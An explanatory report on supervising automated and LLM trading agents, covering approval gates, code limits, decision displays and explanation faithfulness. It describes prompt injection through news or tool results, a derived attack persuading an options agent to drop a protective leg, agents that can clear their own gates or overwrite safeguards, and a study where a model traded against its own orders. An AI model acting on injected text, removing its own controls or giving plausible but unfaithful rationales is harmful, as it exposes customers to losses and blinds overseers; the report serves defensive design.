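# Human supervision of automated trading agents: emergency stops, decision logs and the faithfulness of AI explanations

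## How a trading agent turns data into orders, and where a person can intervene

A trading agent is software that reads data, decides whether to buy or sell, and sends orders to a broker or an exchange. Financial firms have used such software for decades, mostly with rules and statistical models that their own specialists wrote and maintained. In 2026 several American retail platforms opened their systems to agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. A customer who cannot program can now describe a strategy in plain English and leave the software to carry it out, even overnight.

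An account traded by an agent still needs a supervisor, the retail customer or firm employee who is responsible for watching the agent and can stop it. Supervisors have a few tools, including spending limits, approval steps, status displays, stop controls, decision records and written explanations of why the agent traded. Each tool takes effect at a particular point in the agent's work, so it helps to follow one trade from start to finish.

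### One trade from beginning to end

Suppose an agent with a $100,000 account reads a favourable headline about a company, detects that the share price has been rising, and buys 300 shares at $100. It then leaves an order to sell them at $103 and has a rule to sell if the price falls to $97.

The cycle begins with data on prices, news and the state of the account, including any orders the agent has already sent. A rule or a model turns these inputs into a decision, which may well be to do nothing. If the decision is to buy, the agent writes an order, a structured message with the name of the share, the quantity, the type of order and usually a price. The broker then checks, for example, whether the account has enough money and is allowed to trade the instrument. It rejects orders that fail and passes the rest to an exchange, or to a trading firm that takes the other side of retail orders.

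Each match with a seller is called a fill, and one order may need several. Suppose the agent orders 300 shares at $100, but sellers offer only 200 at that price. The agent now holds 200 shares and has an open order for the other 100, meaning an order it has sent that has not yet been fully executed or cancelled. It may get those 100 shares a second later or never. The agent can ask the broker to cancel the order, but if a seller turns up before the request takes effect, the fill stands.

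An account's position is what it holds or owes in an instrument. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short one gains when it falls. An agent that overlooks a partial fill can end up with an unintended position. If it holds only 200 shares but offers 300 at $103 and sells them all, it is short 100 shares, provided the broker allows short selling. The agent then uses the new position and the remaining cash as inputs to its next cycle.

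The type of order affects how certain the agent can be of the price and of trading at all. A market order trades at once at the best prices on offer. If 200 shares are on offer at $100 and the next 100 at $100.30, a market order for 300 costs $30,030, or an average of $100.10 a share. A limit order sets the worst acceptable price, so with a limit of $100 the agent never pays more but may get only 200 shares. The order to sell at $103 is also a limit order, and makes $900 before costs if the price gets that far. A stop order stays inactive until the price reaches a trigger, then becomes a market order (or a limit order, for a stop-limit order). With a stop at $97, the loss in a calm market is about $900. If bad news comes out overnight and the shares open at $92, the same stop sells near $92 and the loss is about $2,400.

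In the running example, the $97 exit is a rule inside the agent's software, not a stop order at the broker. This makes little difference while the agent is running, because it watches the price and, if the price falls to $97, cancels the $103 order and sells. But if the supervisor halts the agent, meaning that it can't send new orders but existing positions are left alone, the $97 rule no longer operates. The $103 order is still open at the broker and can take a profit, but the 300 shares have no protection against a fall in price.

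### Rules, numerical models and language models

The kind of explanation available after a trade depends on how the agent's decision step works. The simplest agents follow a fixed rule, such as "buy 300 shares if the headline is positive and the price has risen 2% in an hour". The rule and its input values at that moment explain the trade completely, but they are not evidence that the rule makes money.

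A trained numerical model replaces the handwritten rule with weights fitted to past data. A very small model might compute a score of 0.2 × headline + 0.8 × price rise, with both inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and buy when the score exceeds 0.6. If the headline is 0.5 and the price rise is 0.9, the score is 0.10 + 0.72 = 0.82, so the agent buys. The headline contributed 0.10 and the price rise contributed 0.72. In a neural network, the inputs interact through thousands or millions of weights, so no simple sum shows what each one contributed. Analysts instead use attribution methods to estimate each input's contribution, and two methods can give different estimates for the same score.

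An LLM trading agent uses a large language model to make at least part of the decision. The model receives the headline, the prices and the customer's instructions as text and generates text in return, including requests to the broker. Most of these agents reach the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes MCP as an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services and act on a user's behalf. A broker that supports MCP offers the agent tools, such as one for reading balances and another for placing an order, and the broker's server carries out each request the model generates.

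A language model can easily generate several kinds of explanation. The reasoning trace is the text it generates before its answer, which the model's provider may hide or show only in summary. The rationale is the reason the agent writes down for its decision. A model can also later turn the stored details of the trade into a plain-language summary for the supervisor. Bloomberg Law's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) includes an anecdote about Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, and his trading bot. When Nvidia's shares surged after an earnings report, the bot generated arguments for and against following the momentum and stayed out, which spared him an estimated $10,000 loss that week. Such text looks like a record of how the decision was made. It can shape the decision because it feeds into whatever the model generates next, but nothing in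 the way these models work guarantees that it includes every factor that determined the outcome.

Some products combine these designs. SoFi's Composer trades on rules that the customer sets in advance and can test against historical prices, according to the personal finance company Finder. The product's disclosures refer to the "AI-generated strategy's logic". Where a model drafts the rule and the rule then does the trading, the rule explains each trade exactly, even if it remains unclear why the model wrote that rule.

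### The retail launches of 2026

Robinhood, a large American retail broker, opened its platform to customers' own agents on May 27, 2026, starting with a test version for shares only. Its launch announcement gave the example of an active trader whose agent tests a strategy on past prices and then deploys it, buying oversold stocks and selling them when they recover (Robinhood, 2026).

Connecting an outside agent takes some technical confidence, and on September 29 Robinhood announced a version inside its own app. The Fortune article *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user named an agent, chose among two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and could then type instructions as plain as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that the agent repeats around the clock. Roberts wrote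 that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but in its announcement Robinhood promised the agents only "soon" and only to eligible US customers.

Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also introduced AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026. Finder compared the disclosures of all five firms and listed the controls they describe. The disclosures place the risk of the agent's decisions on the customer.

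| Product | Controls that Finder lists |
|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Separately funded account; notification of every trade; disconnection at any time; support staff can compare the instruction with the action |
| Public Agents | Customer approves each agent before it goes live; every action stays inside one brokerage environment |
| SoFi Composer | Customer sets the rules in advance and can test them on past data |
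| Coinbase for Agents | Isolated sub-account; customer sets capital limits, permitted assets and a cap on trade size |
| Coinbase Advisor | Customer approves every action |
| Webull MCP Server | Direct connection to the customer's main account; no separate sub-account in the disclosures |

These are the firms' descriptions of their own products, and Finder did not test whether the controls work. The products still differ considerably, since an agent at Coinbase can lose what is in its sub-account, while an agent at Webull connects to the main account.

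Public figures on uptake come mostly from Robinhood. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts as of early July. Robinhood (2026) announced on September 29 that over 150,000 customers had opened one. That is about one in 190 of the 28.7 million funded customers in Robinhood's (2026) operating data for the end of September. On the October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev put the assets in these accounts at more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). This Chinese translation of the call gives two different counts of the company's paying subscribers, so the asset figure may be inaccurate too. If it is right, the average is around $1,700 per customer, and the $100,000 account in the running example is far larger than most.

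Robinhood reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per customer. Reading a balance counts as a use, so the figure probably reflects far more lookups than trades. Roberts, however, described it as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day.

### Where a person can act

A supervisor can set limits beforehand, approve an order, watch the agent, stop it, and review its work afterwards. Robinhood's product has a feature for each of these.

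Limits are set before the cycle starts. Robinhood confines the agent to the money in its dedicated account, which caps what the customer can lose on shares bought without borrowing. A pre-trade limit is a narrower check, written in code outside the model, that blocks any order exceeding a set size, loss or count. For example, a limit of $20,000 per order would block a $30,000 purchase of 300 shares at $100 each, whatever reasons the model gave.

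An approval gate holds an order back from the broker until a person accepts or rejects it. In May, Robinhood promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". For its in-app agents in September, Robinhood required approval of each trade by default but let customers switch this off. (Roberts wrongly described the setting as opt-in.) A drawback of approval is the delay. If the price rises to $101 while the supervisor reads, a limit order to buy at $100 goes unfilled and a market order fills at a higher price.

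Once the order has gone out, the supervisor can only watch and react. Robinhood notifies the customer whenever the agent trades and shows its activity and its profit or loss in real time, and the customer can disconnect it with one tap. Robinhood describes this button as a way to pause trading but does not specify in the announcement what happens to open orders, and disconnecting an agent is not the same as selling what it has bought. Robinhood also warns in the announcement that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

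In February 2026, for example, a bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier and instructed it to "make no mistakes". Finder points out that the transfer happened in the seconds before anyone could react. A stop button or an activity feed would have come too late, but a cap on transfer size or a required approval takes effect before the money moves. Finder's conclusion that none of the usual precautions would have stopped the transfer therefore seems too pessimistic.

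The last stage is review, when Robinhood's support staff can examine what the customer asked for and what the agent did if a trade looks wrong. They can then determine whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but not why it bought. The Decoder noted that FINRA, the regulator of US brokers, lists hard-to-follow decisions among the risks of AI agents in its 2026 supervisory report.

### Two explanations of one trade

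Suppose the supervisor asks why the agent bought the 300 shares and gets two answers. One is that the headline pointed to higher earnings, which the market had not yet priced in. The other is that the price had been rising quickly, and the agent buys shares when that happens.

If the agent used the small numerical model above, the answer about the price better explains why it bought. Without the headline, the score would have been 0.72, still above the threshold of 0.6, and the agent would have bought anyway. Without the price rise, the score would have been 0.10, and it would have done nothing. The answer about the price is therefore high in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names the factors that produced the decision. Many readers would prefer the answer about earnings because it sounds like an analyst's reasoning. That answer is high in plausibility, the degree to which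 an explanation convinces a reader. An explanation can have both qualities or neither, and it can be faithful even if the trade was foolish.

With an LLM trading agent, the supervisor has no two-term sum to check, and the model can give either answer equally fluently. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the agent trades on headlines will expect it to stay inactive on days without news, and may try to make it safer by giving it a better news source, but the agent will keep buying whatever rises fast.

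## Deciding what needs a person's approval and what code must limit

A supervisor who can't tell why an agent proposed a trade can still control whether it goes through. For each kind of action, code can block it regardless of the model's explanation, a person can approve or reject it, or the agent can act first and a person can review the result later. Blocking also stops some good trades, approval takes time and attention, and automatic action lets mistakes reach the market.

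*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a trading agent built around this choice. Code checks whether an order exceeds a limit, since that is arithmetic, while a person decides whether an exit price is too close to the market, since that requires judgement. The following would be one reasonable division for the running example, which has a $100,000 account.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
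| Order worth more than $40,000 | Code blocks it | The limit holds however good the agent's argument is |
| Purchase of 300 shares at $100 | Person approves it | It commits 30% of the account to one reading of the news |
| Purchase worth less than $5,000 | Automatic | A mistake costs little, and delay may cost more |
| Sale of the 300 shares at $97 | Automatic | It reduces risk, and the price may keep falling while a person reads |
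| Moving the exit from $97 to $94 | Person approves it | It doubles the planned loss from $900 to $1,800 |
| Raising a limit or switching off approval | Code blocks the agent; only the supervisor can do it | Otherwise the agent could remove every other control |

A pre-trade limit on order value can stop an agent from closing a position. If the agent buys 300 shares twice, each order is worth $30,000 and passes the $40,000 check. When the price falls to $97, the agent tries to sell all 600 shares for $58,200, and the same check rejects the sale. The supervisor therefore needs a cap on the total position as well as on each order, and an exemption for reduce-only orders, which can shrink a position but never enlarge or reverse it. AllPath's value limits, for example, never block an order that closes an option position, because a check that traps the supervisor in a losing position is dangerous.

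### How much freedom existing agents have

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined how agents that trade options divide these decisions. They scored 26 systems that they found by searching research papers, brokers' documentation and the code-sharing site GitHub. Eight are brokers' own interfaces for agents, two are academic designs, and seven are open-source projects with at least 20 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. They chose the other nine, all less popular, to cover designs that the rest lacked.

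Their autonomy scale runs from A0 to A4. Each grade reflects the most permissive setting that a system's documentation or code allows.

| Level | What happens to an order | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | The system gives advice and can't place orders | 4 |
| A1 | Code chooses the trade, and the model can only decline it | 2 |
| A2 | A person approves every order in every documented configuration | 3 |
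| A3 | A gate exists, but the agent can clear it, it is off by default, or a documented setting removes it | 7 |
| A4 | No gate | 10 |

Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders, 17 can do so with no mandatory human step, and only three always require a person's approval.

The A1 design has only two examples here but deserves more attention. In one of them, alpaca-options-agent, a fixed program checks every candidate trade before the model receives it, and the model can't revive a trade that the program rejected. In the running example, a rule would propose the 300-share trade and the model would read the headline only to decide whether to cancel it. A misleading headline could then make the model cancel a good trade or allow a poor one, but it couldn't produce a trade that the rule had not proposed.

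Robinhood's options service is at A3 because customers can choose to skip approval. The agents inside Robinhood's app have a similar setting. Hammer (2026), in *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot*, warns that the planned Loops could carry out trading instructions even in extreme volatility. If a customer turns approval off to save time in a calm week and forgets to turn it back on, the agent can still trade without approval when the market becomes volatile.

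Wang and Saxena chose nine of the 26 systems for variety, so the figure of 17 in 26 is not an estimate for all trading agents. Of the other 17 systems, 13 can trade with no mandatory human step, including six of the eight broker interfaces. The scores are based on public documents and code, so they may miss checks that a broker does not publish. One person and a language model did the scoring, and no second person tested whether the grades were consistent. An A3 grade also overstates the agent's autonomy for a customer who leaves approval switched on.

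### Gates that the agent can clear

Several of the A3 systems have a step that looks like approval but involves no person. The broker tastytrade, for example, requires a dry run before each order. The agent sends the proposed order, the server checks it and returns a token, and the agent must send the token back within 60 seconds to place the order. The dry run confirms that the agent's two requests match and can catch a malformed order, but an agent that has decided on a bad trade will complete both steps.

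The tastytrade token is therefore not an approval gate, and several open-source projects have equally weak arrangements. In trading_skills, the order tool does a dry run unless the model sets the "execute" parameter to true. The tasty-agent project requires confirmation only in the model's instructions, and its order tool trades on a single call. A third project, schwab-mcp, asks a person for approval through the chat service Discord, but a documented start-up option removes this step.

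Limits written in code can fail if the agent can change them. Wang and Saxena assessed OpenProphet, an open-source trading agent published by Jake Nesler. OpenProphet stores all of its safeguards in one object, which it can overwrite with a single call.

Written instructions reduce accidental mistakes, but they are a poor defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, news item or tool result that the model reads. The model receives both the safeguard and the attack as text in the same context, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the safeguard.

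Wang and Saxena recommend sending confirmation through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as the broker's app. They also recommend tying the approval to a digest of the order, a short code computed from its contents. If the agent changes the quantity from 300 to 3,000 after the supervisor approves, the digest no longer matches and the broker rejects the order.

### A dangerous order can look routine

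Wang and Saxena use options to illustrate a weakness in even a real approval gate. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a set price, the strike, until an expiry date. The seller collects a payment and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer uses that right.

Suppose the agent expects a share to stay above $100. It sells a put with a strike of $100, buys another with a strike of $95, and collects $1 a share more than it pays. Traders call this pair a bull put spread. If the share finishes above $100, both puts expire worthless and the agent keeps $100 per contract. If the share falls to $80, or even to zero, the agent must buy at $100 but can sell at $95. It loses $5 a share, less the $1 it collected, or $400 per contract.

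Without the $95 put, which traders call the protective leg of the spread, the agent must still buy at $100, but nobody is obliged to take the shares from it at $95. If the share price falls to $80, the agent loses $1,900 per contract, and at zero it loses (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900. (An agent that never paid for the $95 put would collect a little more than $1 and lose slightly less.) On ten contracts, the worst case rises from $4,000 to $99,000, almost the whole account in the running example. The equivalent omission with call options, which give the right to buy, makes the potential loss unlimited, because a share price has no upper limit.

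The agent's opinion of the share is the same in both versions. An attacker could encourage the change without writing anything false, for example by pointing out that the protective put expires worthless in most months and lowers returns. A filter that looks for false claims or hidden commands would miss this. Wang and Saxena derived the attack from the arithmetic of options and did not test it on running agents. They also found no public report of an autonomous options agent causing a real loss.

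The example is still a fair test of the approval screen. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require customers to approve every order an agent drafts, yet both allow orders with unlimited possible loss if the account has permission for them. If the agent drops the spread's protective leg, the customer sees an ordinary ticket that collects a premium. An expert might notice the missing leg, but the ticket does not show the article that led the agent to drop it, and few people can check by eye any volatility figures the agent quotes in support.

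Code can easily calculate the worst loss at expiry, which the customer is likely to miss. The calculation needs only the strikes, the quantities and the premium, not an opinion about the market. A screen that showed "maximum loss $9,900" beside the account's limit of, say, $1,000 per contract would make the problem obvious. Better still, code could reject the order before it reached the screen. The person would then only have to judge whether this is a sensible bet on this share at this time.

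### What code should limit, and what the limits cost

For shares bought without borrowing, a limit on size also limits loss, since 300 shares at $100 can't lose more than $30,000. This isn't true of short positions, where a cap of one contract still allows a $9,900 loss on a put or an unlimited loss on a call. For these positions, code has to compute the possible loss directly. Only four of the 22 order-placing systems in Wang and Saxena's study calculate and enforce a maximum loss before entering a trade.

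Ten of the 22 systems enforce some pre-trade limit outside the model. Under the study's definition, a mandatory human confirmation counts as a limit even without a numerical cap. The ten include the three systems that always require approval, so as few as seven may have a limit in code.

Wang and Saxena propose that brokers compute the maximum loss for the whole order and for each leg alone, and reject the order if any of these losses exceeds the account's cap. Checking each leg matters because the short put may fill before the protective one. But a strict check of each leg would also reject the sound spread, because its short leg alone can lose $9,900. Sending both legs as a single order that the broker fills together, as alpaca-options-agent does, prevents the short put from filling first on entry.

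Every limit also stops some legitimate trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated market. It ran two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, through 1,680 short sessions. In half of them, the model had to buy a set quantity at a low price. In the rest, it acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time. Some sessions had almost no order checks. In others, the system rejected an order if it was too large, if it added a third price level on one side, or if it would trade against the agent's own open order. The strictest setup also capped the total quantity of open orders on each side.

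The purchase task is closer to what a retail customer would ask for, and the checks interfered with it only slightly. Neither model triggered a conduct alert, and the total cap lowered the share of the order that Haiku completed by about five percentage points. In market making, every alert came from the agent trading with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions when it had only the task description and no checks. The checks reduced that to zero, but they also reduced two-sided trading by about 15% across all of Sonnet's market-making sessions.

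Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the restriction on price levels, which had nothing to do with self-trading. Another 16 would have traded against Sonnet's own orders, and nine exceeded the total cap. A supervisor who logs the reason for each rejection can see which limit to loosen while keeping the useful ones.

The checks reject any order that would cause a self-trade, so the zero alerts are little evidence of how the model behaves. A one-sentence reminder about conduct is a more informative test because the model can ignore it. With the reminder and no checks, Sonnet traded with itself in two of 30 sessions instead of 10, with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and adding it reduced Haiku's trading with no detectable benefit. Wording can therefore improve a model's behaviour, but two failures in 30 sessions would be too many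 for a control that has to work every time.

A limit's effect depends heavily on how tight it is. Nandi and colleagues also ran simple scripted traders through the same market. At its normal level, the total cap did not affect a scheduled buyer, but halving the cap cut the share of the order the buyer completed by about 20 percentage points. The simulator's authors designed its market rules, alerts and limits, and the language models all came from one company, so these figures are better evidence about how to test a limit than about what number a customer should choose.

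### Approving changes to the agent's rules

An agent that can revise its own strategy raises a different problem, because one bad rule can produce many bad trades. AllPath, which Zhang has run since August 2026, has the most detailed public description of any such system. It trades shares and options in a paper account, which uses live market prices but no real money. A second account mirrors Zhang's actual holdings but never sends an order.

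Each AllPath strategy is a file that contains the reason for holding a share, the rules for buying and selling, the level of approval those rules need, and whether the strategy is active. During market hours, ordinary code with no language model compares the rules with current prices. After the close, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes. It can rewrite the reason and the rules, but code prevents it from changing the active status or the approval level, so it can't give itself permission to trade without approval.

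Zhang and Li report that from August 11 to 27, every change proposed in the nightly review waited for approval from Zhang, the system's only operator. Zhang approved four and rejected two. All six had passed the checks in code.

One of the approved changes fixed a serious error that the nightly review had found. A strategy was supposed to stop buying once the position reached 12% of the account, and its limit was written as "12". The system stored percentages as decimals, so it read the limit as 1,200%, which the position could never reach. A limit in code protects the account only if someone tests that it can block an order.

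Both rejected proposals concerned chip makers whose shares had risen above the prices at which the existing rules would buy them. The agent proposed adding purchases near the current price. Zhang believed that chip stocks move in cycles and preferred to wait for them to fall. The proposals had no faults in their code or arguments, but Zhang disagreed with the agent about the market, and no automatic check could have settled that disagreement.

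On the evening of August 27, Zhang stopped requiring approval for the nightly changes. Over the next five weeks the system applied 56 of them automatically, each within about two minutes, and the checks in code again rejected none. Changes that Zhang discussed with the agent in chat still needed approval. Of 57 such proposals, Zhang approved 53 and rejected one, and newer versions replaced the other three.

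The agent added 19 new rules through the automatic channel, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang may have removed some for reasons other than a fault, such as reorganising a strategy, so the 58% removal rate is not an error rate. The removals do show that Zhang still reviewed rules after approval was no longer required, but did so later. In an account with real money, those 11 rules could have affected trades for about a week before a person decided against them.

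The automatic changes also moved four exit prices closer to the market and five further away. AllPath's checks treat both kinds of move alike, although moving an exit further away increases the possible loss. A supervisor could let the agent tighten exits on its own but require approval to loosen them, as in the table at the start of this section.

AllPath shows that these events can happen, but it can't show which policy is safer. Zhang is both the operator and an author of the paper, and explained the two rejections from memory some weeks later. No money was at risk, and people may make different approval decisions when it is. The two periods came one after the other in a changing market. Six decisions, two of them rejections, are far too few to predict how many of the 56 later changes Zhang would have stopped. A drawdown breaker would have restored human approval if the account's value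 had fallen far enough, but it never tripped.

### The cost of waiting

Zhang's six decisions on nightly changes took a median of 8.8 hours, ranging from 11 minutes to more than three days over a weekend. This delay hardly matters for a change to a long-term strategy, because the agent proposes it after the close and an answer before the next morning's trading is soon enough.

Orders can't wait as long for approval. Only 12 share orders went through AllPath's approval queue, and Zhang approved 11 of them. According to the agent's own notes, the delay was roughly 20 to 120 minutes, and two trades in the chip maker Micron missed their price limits. A rule to take profits above $1,050 sold at $1,038, and a rule to buy below $1,030 bought at $1,034. Those misses were small, but delaying a protective exit could lose much more. If the running example's sale at $97 waited for approval while the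 price dropped to $92, the supervisor would lose another $1,500 on 300 shares. This is the main reason to approve the exit rule in advance and let the sale happen automatically.

### What belongs on an approval card

An approval card is the screen or message on which the supervisor accepts or rejects one action. Prices and rules can change before the supervisor responds, so the card has to describe what approval would do now. AllPath's demonstration data includes an order to buy $2,000 of the chip maker AMD, under a rule that applies when the price is below $155. The price was $154.62 when the rule triggered and has risen 6.2% to $164.15 by the time the card appears. Showing only the original price could lead the supervisor to approve a purchase meant for a price dip that had already ended. AllPath's card shows both prices, the change between them, the estimated number of shares at the current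 price, and whether the market is open.

Proposed rule changes can also go out of date. Suppose that on Monday the agent proposes a new version of a strategy, with the exit unchanged at $97, and on Tuesday the supervisor raises the exit to $98. Approving Monday's version on Wednesday would return the exit to $97 without warning. A reviewer found a fault of this kind in AllPath before release. The system now compares the proposal with the current file whenever the supervisor opens the card, and blocks the proposal if the file has changed since the agent wrote it.

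Each approval should also work only once, so that a supervisor who taps a link twice on a slow connection doesn't place the order twice. AllPath's approval links expire after 24 hours and stop working after the first use, even if the order then fails. A 24-hour limit is reasonable for a rule change but far too long for most orders. It would be better for those approvals to expire after a few minutes or once the price has moved by a set amount.

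Zhang and Li's list of the fields on AllPath's order card does not include the maximum loss. Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker calculate and display it. The card below combines their recommendation with AllPath's fields for the running example, assuming the price has risen to $101 while the order waited.

| Field | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Order | Buy 300 shares, limit $100 |
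| Price at decision | $100 |
| Price now | $101, up 1% |
| If approved now | The order waits at the broker and fills only if the price returns to $100 |
| Size | $30,000, or 30% of the account |
| Possible loss | About $900 at the $97 exit; about $2,400 if the shares open at $92; $30,000 at most |
| Expiry | In 10 minutes, or at once if the price passes $102 |
| Use | Once, for this exact order |

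Code can fill in every row without using the model. The agent's rationale may appear below the rows, but none of the numbers should come from it.

### Forty decisions a day

Suppose the agent makes 40 decisions in a trading day and sends a card for each one. If a careful reading takes three minutes, the supervisor spends two hours on approvals. The American stock market is open for six and a half hours, so a card arrives about every ten minutes. Reading faster would reduce the total time but not the number of interruptions. AllPath doesn't show how well a person copes with this workload, because Zhang handled only about two chat proposals per trading day.

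Sorting the actions first reduces the supervisor's work. Suppose 25 of the 40 decisions are to do nothing, which need a record but no approval. Of the 15 orders that remain, six sell shares the account already holds and six are purchases below $5,000. That leaves the supervisor three cards to read, which takes nine minutes.

The small purchases still need a limit on their combined value. Six orders of $4,900 add up to $29,400, almost as much as the purchase of 300 shares that required approval. Code should keep a running total of automatic purchases and, when it reaches a set amount, such as $10,000 a day, send the next purchase to the supervisor.

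## Showing the supervisor the true state of the account

Approval covers only a few of the agent's actions. The supervisor relies on a display of the account to catch problems in the rest, and that display can look normal when something is badly wrong. All four live strategies in AllPath were once in "draft" status for days. Its monitoring program checks only active strategies, so nothing was checking their stop-loss rules. Every page still showed the strategies as usual, and Zhang found the fault by hand.

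A list of positions and profits can be accurate to the cent without revealing this fault. The supervisor also needs to see whether the exit rules are working, how old each figure is and whether it matches the broker's records. In the running example, with the share price down to $98.60, the display might look like this.

| Item | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Agent | Running; finished its last cycle 20 seconds ago; next one due in 40 seconds |
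| Position, from the broker | 300 shares bought at $100, now worth $29,580 |
| Open orders | Sell 300 at $103; broker accepted it at 10:02; none filled |
| Orders in an unknown state | None |
| Loss against limit | $420 of the $1,500 allowed today; $900 if the exit sells at $97 |
| Price | $98.60, 4 seconds old |
| Exit rule at $97 | Active in the agent's software, last checked 20 seconds ago; no stop order at the broker |
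| Agent's record against broker's report | They matched 30 seconds ago |
| Watching now | A program checks the exit rule; alerts go to the supervisor's phone; no person is at the screen |

The age of each figure matters because a frozen figure looks the same as a steady one. If the price feed stopped at $98.60 and the shares then fell to $95, the screen would still show a loss of $420 when the real loss was $1,500. The exit rule reads the same feed, so it wouldn't sell. Once a price is too old, the display should replace the loss with "unknown" and give the time of the last good figure.

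AllPath checks its rules at fixed intervals, which have ranged from 15 to 60 minutes. If the last check was 40 minutes ago, that is normal on an hourly schedule but a fault on a 15-minute one, so the screen should also show when the next check is due.

### Three faults behind normal-looking pages

After the draft incident, Zhang added a "not monitored" badge that stays on every page where an unwatched strategy appears. A separate line now shows either the minutes since the last check or "monitoring paused: market closed".

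A wrong label caused a second incident. AllPath submitted an order at 16:27 on a Monday, and the broker filled it at 09:34 on Tuesday. The page showed the submission time as the fill time, so Zhang misunderstood the state of the trade for 17 hours. If the order had been the running example's sale at $97, the supervisor would have believed overnight that the 300 shares were sold, while the account still held them and was exposed to bad news.

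AllPath now shows submission and fill times in separate columns. The language model's instructions and memory use the same labels, because a model that reads "filled" for an order that was only submitted will repeat the mistake in its reports. The page shows "fill pending" only while the program is still checking the broker for updates. After that, it shows "status unconfirmed".

In the third incident, the broker's server returned the standard web code for success but no order number. AllPath logged the orders as submitted, although they never existed. This used up five rules that fire only once and then stay off until a person re-arms them, so the trades were not made and the rules could not fire again. Zhang noticed the problem by reading the log. The main repair was to the code, which now treats a reply without an order number as an error. It would also help if the display showed a warning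 beside any used-up rule that has no matching order at the broker.

### Comparing the agent's record with the broker's report

Reconciliation, a routine comparison of the agent's own record of the account with what the broker reports, would have exposed the five missing orders without a person reading the log. The two can differ whenever a message gets lost or arrives late.

Suppose the agent sends its order for 300 shares and receives a server error. *General REST API Information*, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, tells developers not to treat such an error as a failure, because the order could have succeeded. A companion page, *Response format*, tells them to query the order's status. If the agent assumes failure and sends the order again, it may end up with 600 shares, or 60% of the account. If it wrongly assumes success, it may later try to sell shares it doesn't own. The display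 should therefore list the order as "unknown", and code should count its $30,000 against the position cap until the broker answers.

Ordinary code should do the comparison, separately from the model. Every minute or so, it fetches positions, open orders and recent fills from the broker and matches each order by its number. A fill can reach one record a second before the other, so the code checks again after a few seconds and reports only the differences that remain.

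| Agent's record | Broker's report | Likely cause | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 shares | 200 shares, 100 still on order | The agent missed a partial fill | Cut the $103 sell order to 200 shares |
| Order failed, no shares | 300 shares | The order succeeded despite an error message | Apply the $97 exit to the 300 shares |
| Order submitted | No such order | The broker never accepted it | Mark it "not accepted" and re-arm the rule |
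| One order to sell 300 | Two orders to sell 300 | The agent replaced an order, but the old one stayed open | Cancel one of them |

The last row shows why comparing positions isn't enough. Binance has an error code for a request that places the new order but fails to cancel the old one. If this happened while the agent in the running example was lowering its target from $103 to $102, both records would show 300 shares, but the account would have orders to sell 600. A rise to $103 could then leave the account short 300 shares.

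When the agent's record and the broker's differ, the supervisor should see both figures and the time of each. The broker's figure is the better guide to what the account can sell, but silently copying it into the agent's record would hide a fault that may recur. Until someone finds the cause, code can block new purchases and allow sales only up to the quantity the broker reports. The broker's figures can also be out of date. AllPath's nightly report for October 8, 2026 included a warning that its position values looked unchanged since the start of the session and might not include the day's closing prices.

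Retail customers can do a simple version of this check themselves. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools that let an agent read positions and order history, but a model asked what the account holds might answer from earlier text in the conversation instead of calling those tools. The customer can look at the Activity section of the account, which lists every order and doesn't depend on the model.

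### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Reconciliation can't catch an order that was the wrong size from the start, because both records will contain the same wrong number. Citigroup's trading error of May 2, 2022 was of this kind. A person made it, but supervisors of trading agents use the same kinds of displays and alerts that failed in that case.

A trader at the bank's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

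The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down and the software had substituted −1 for the missing price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, reports that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. One click overrode all the others, and the trader didn't have to scroll through them first. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, again because the price was missing. A final confirmation box did show the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader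 clicked "OK".

The hard blocks had removed $248 billion of orders, and later controls rejected or suspended most of the rest. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after the first orders went out. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% in the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. In 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered weaknesses in the firm's controls going back to 2018.

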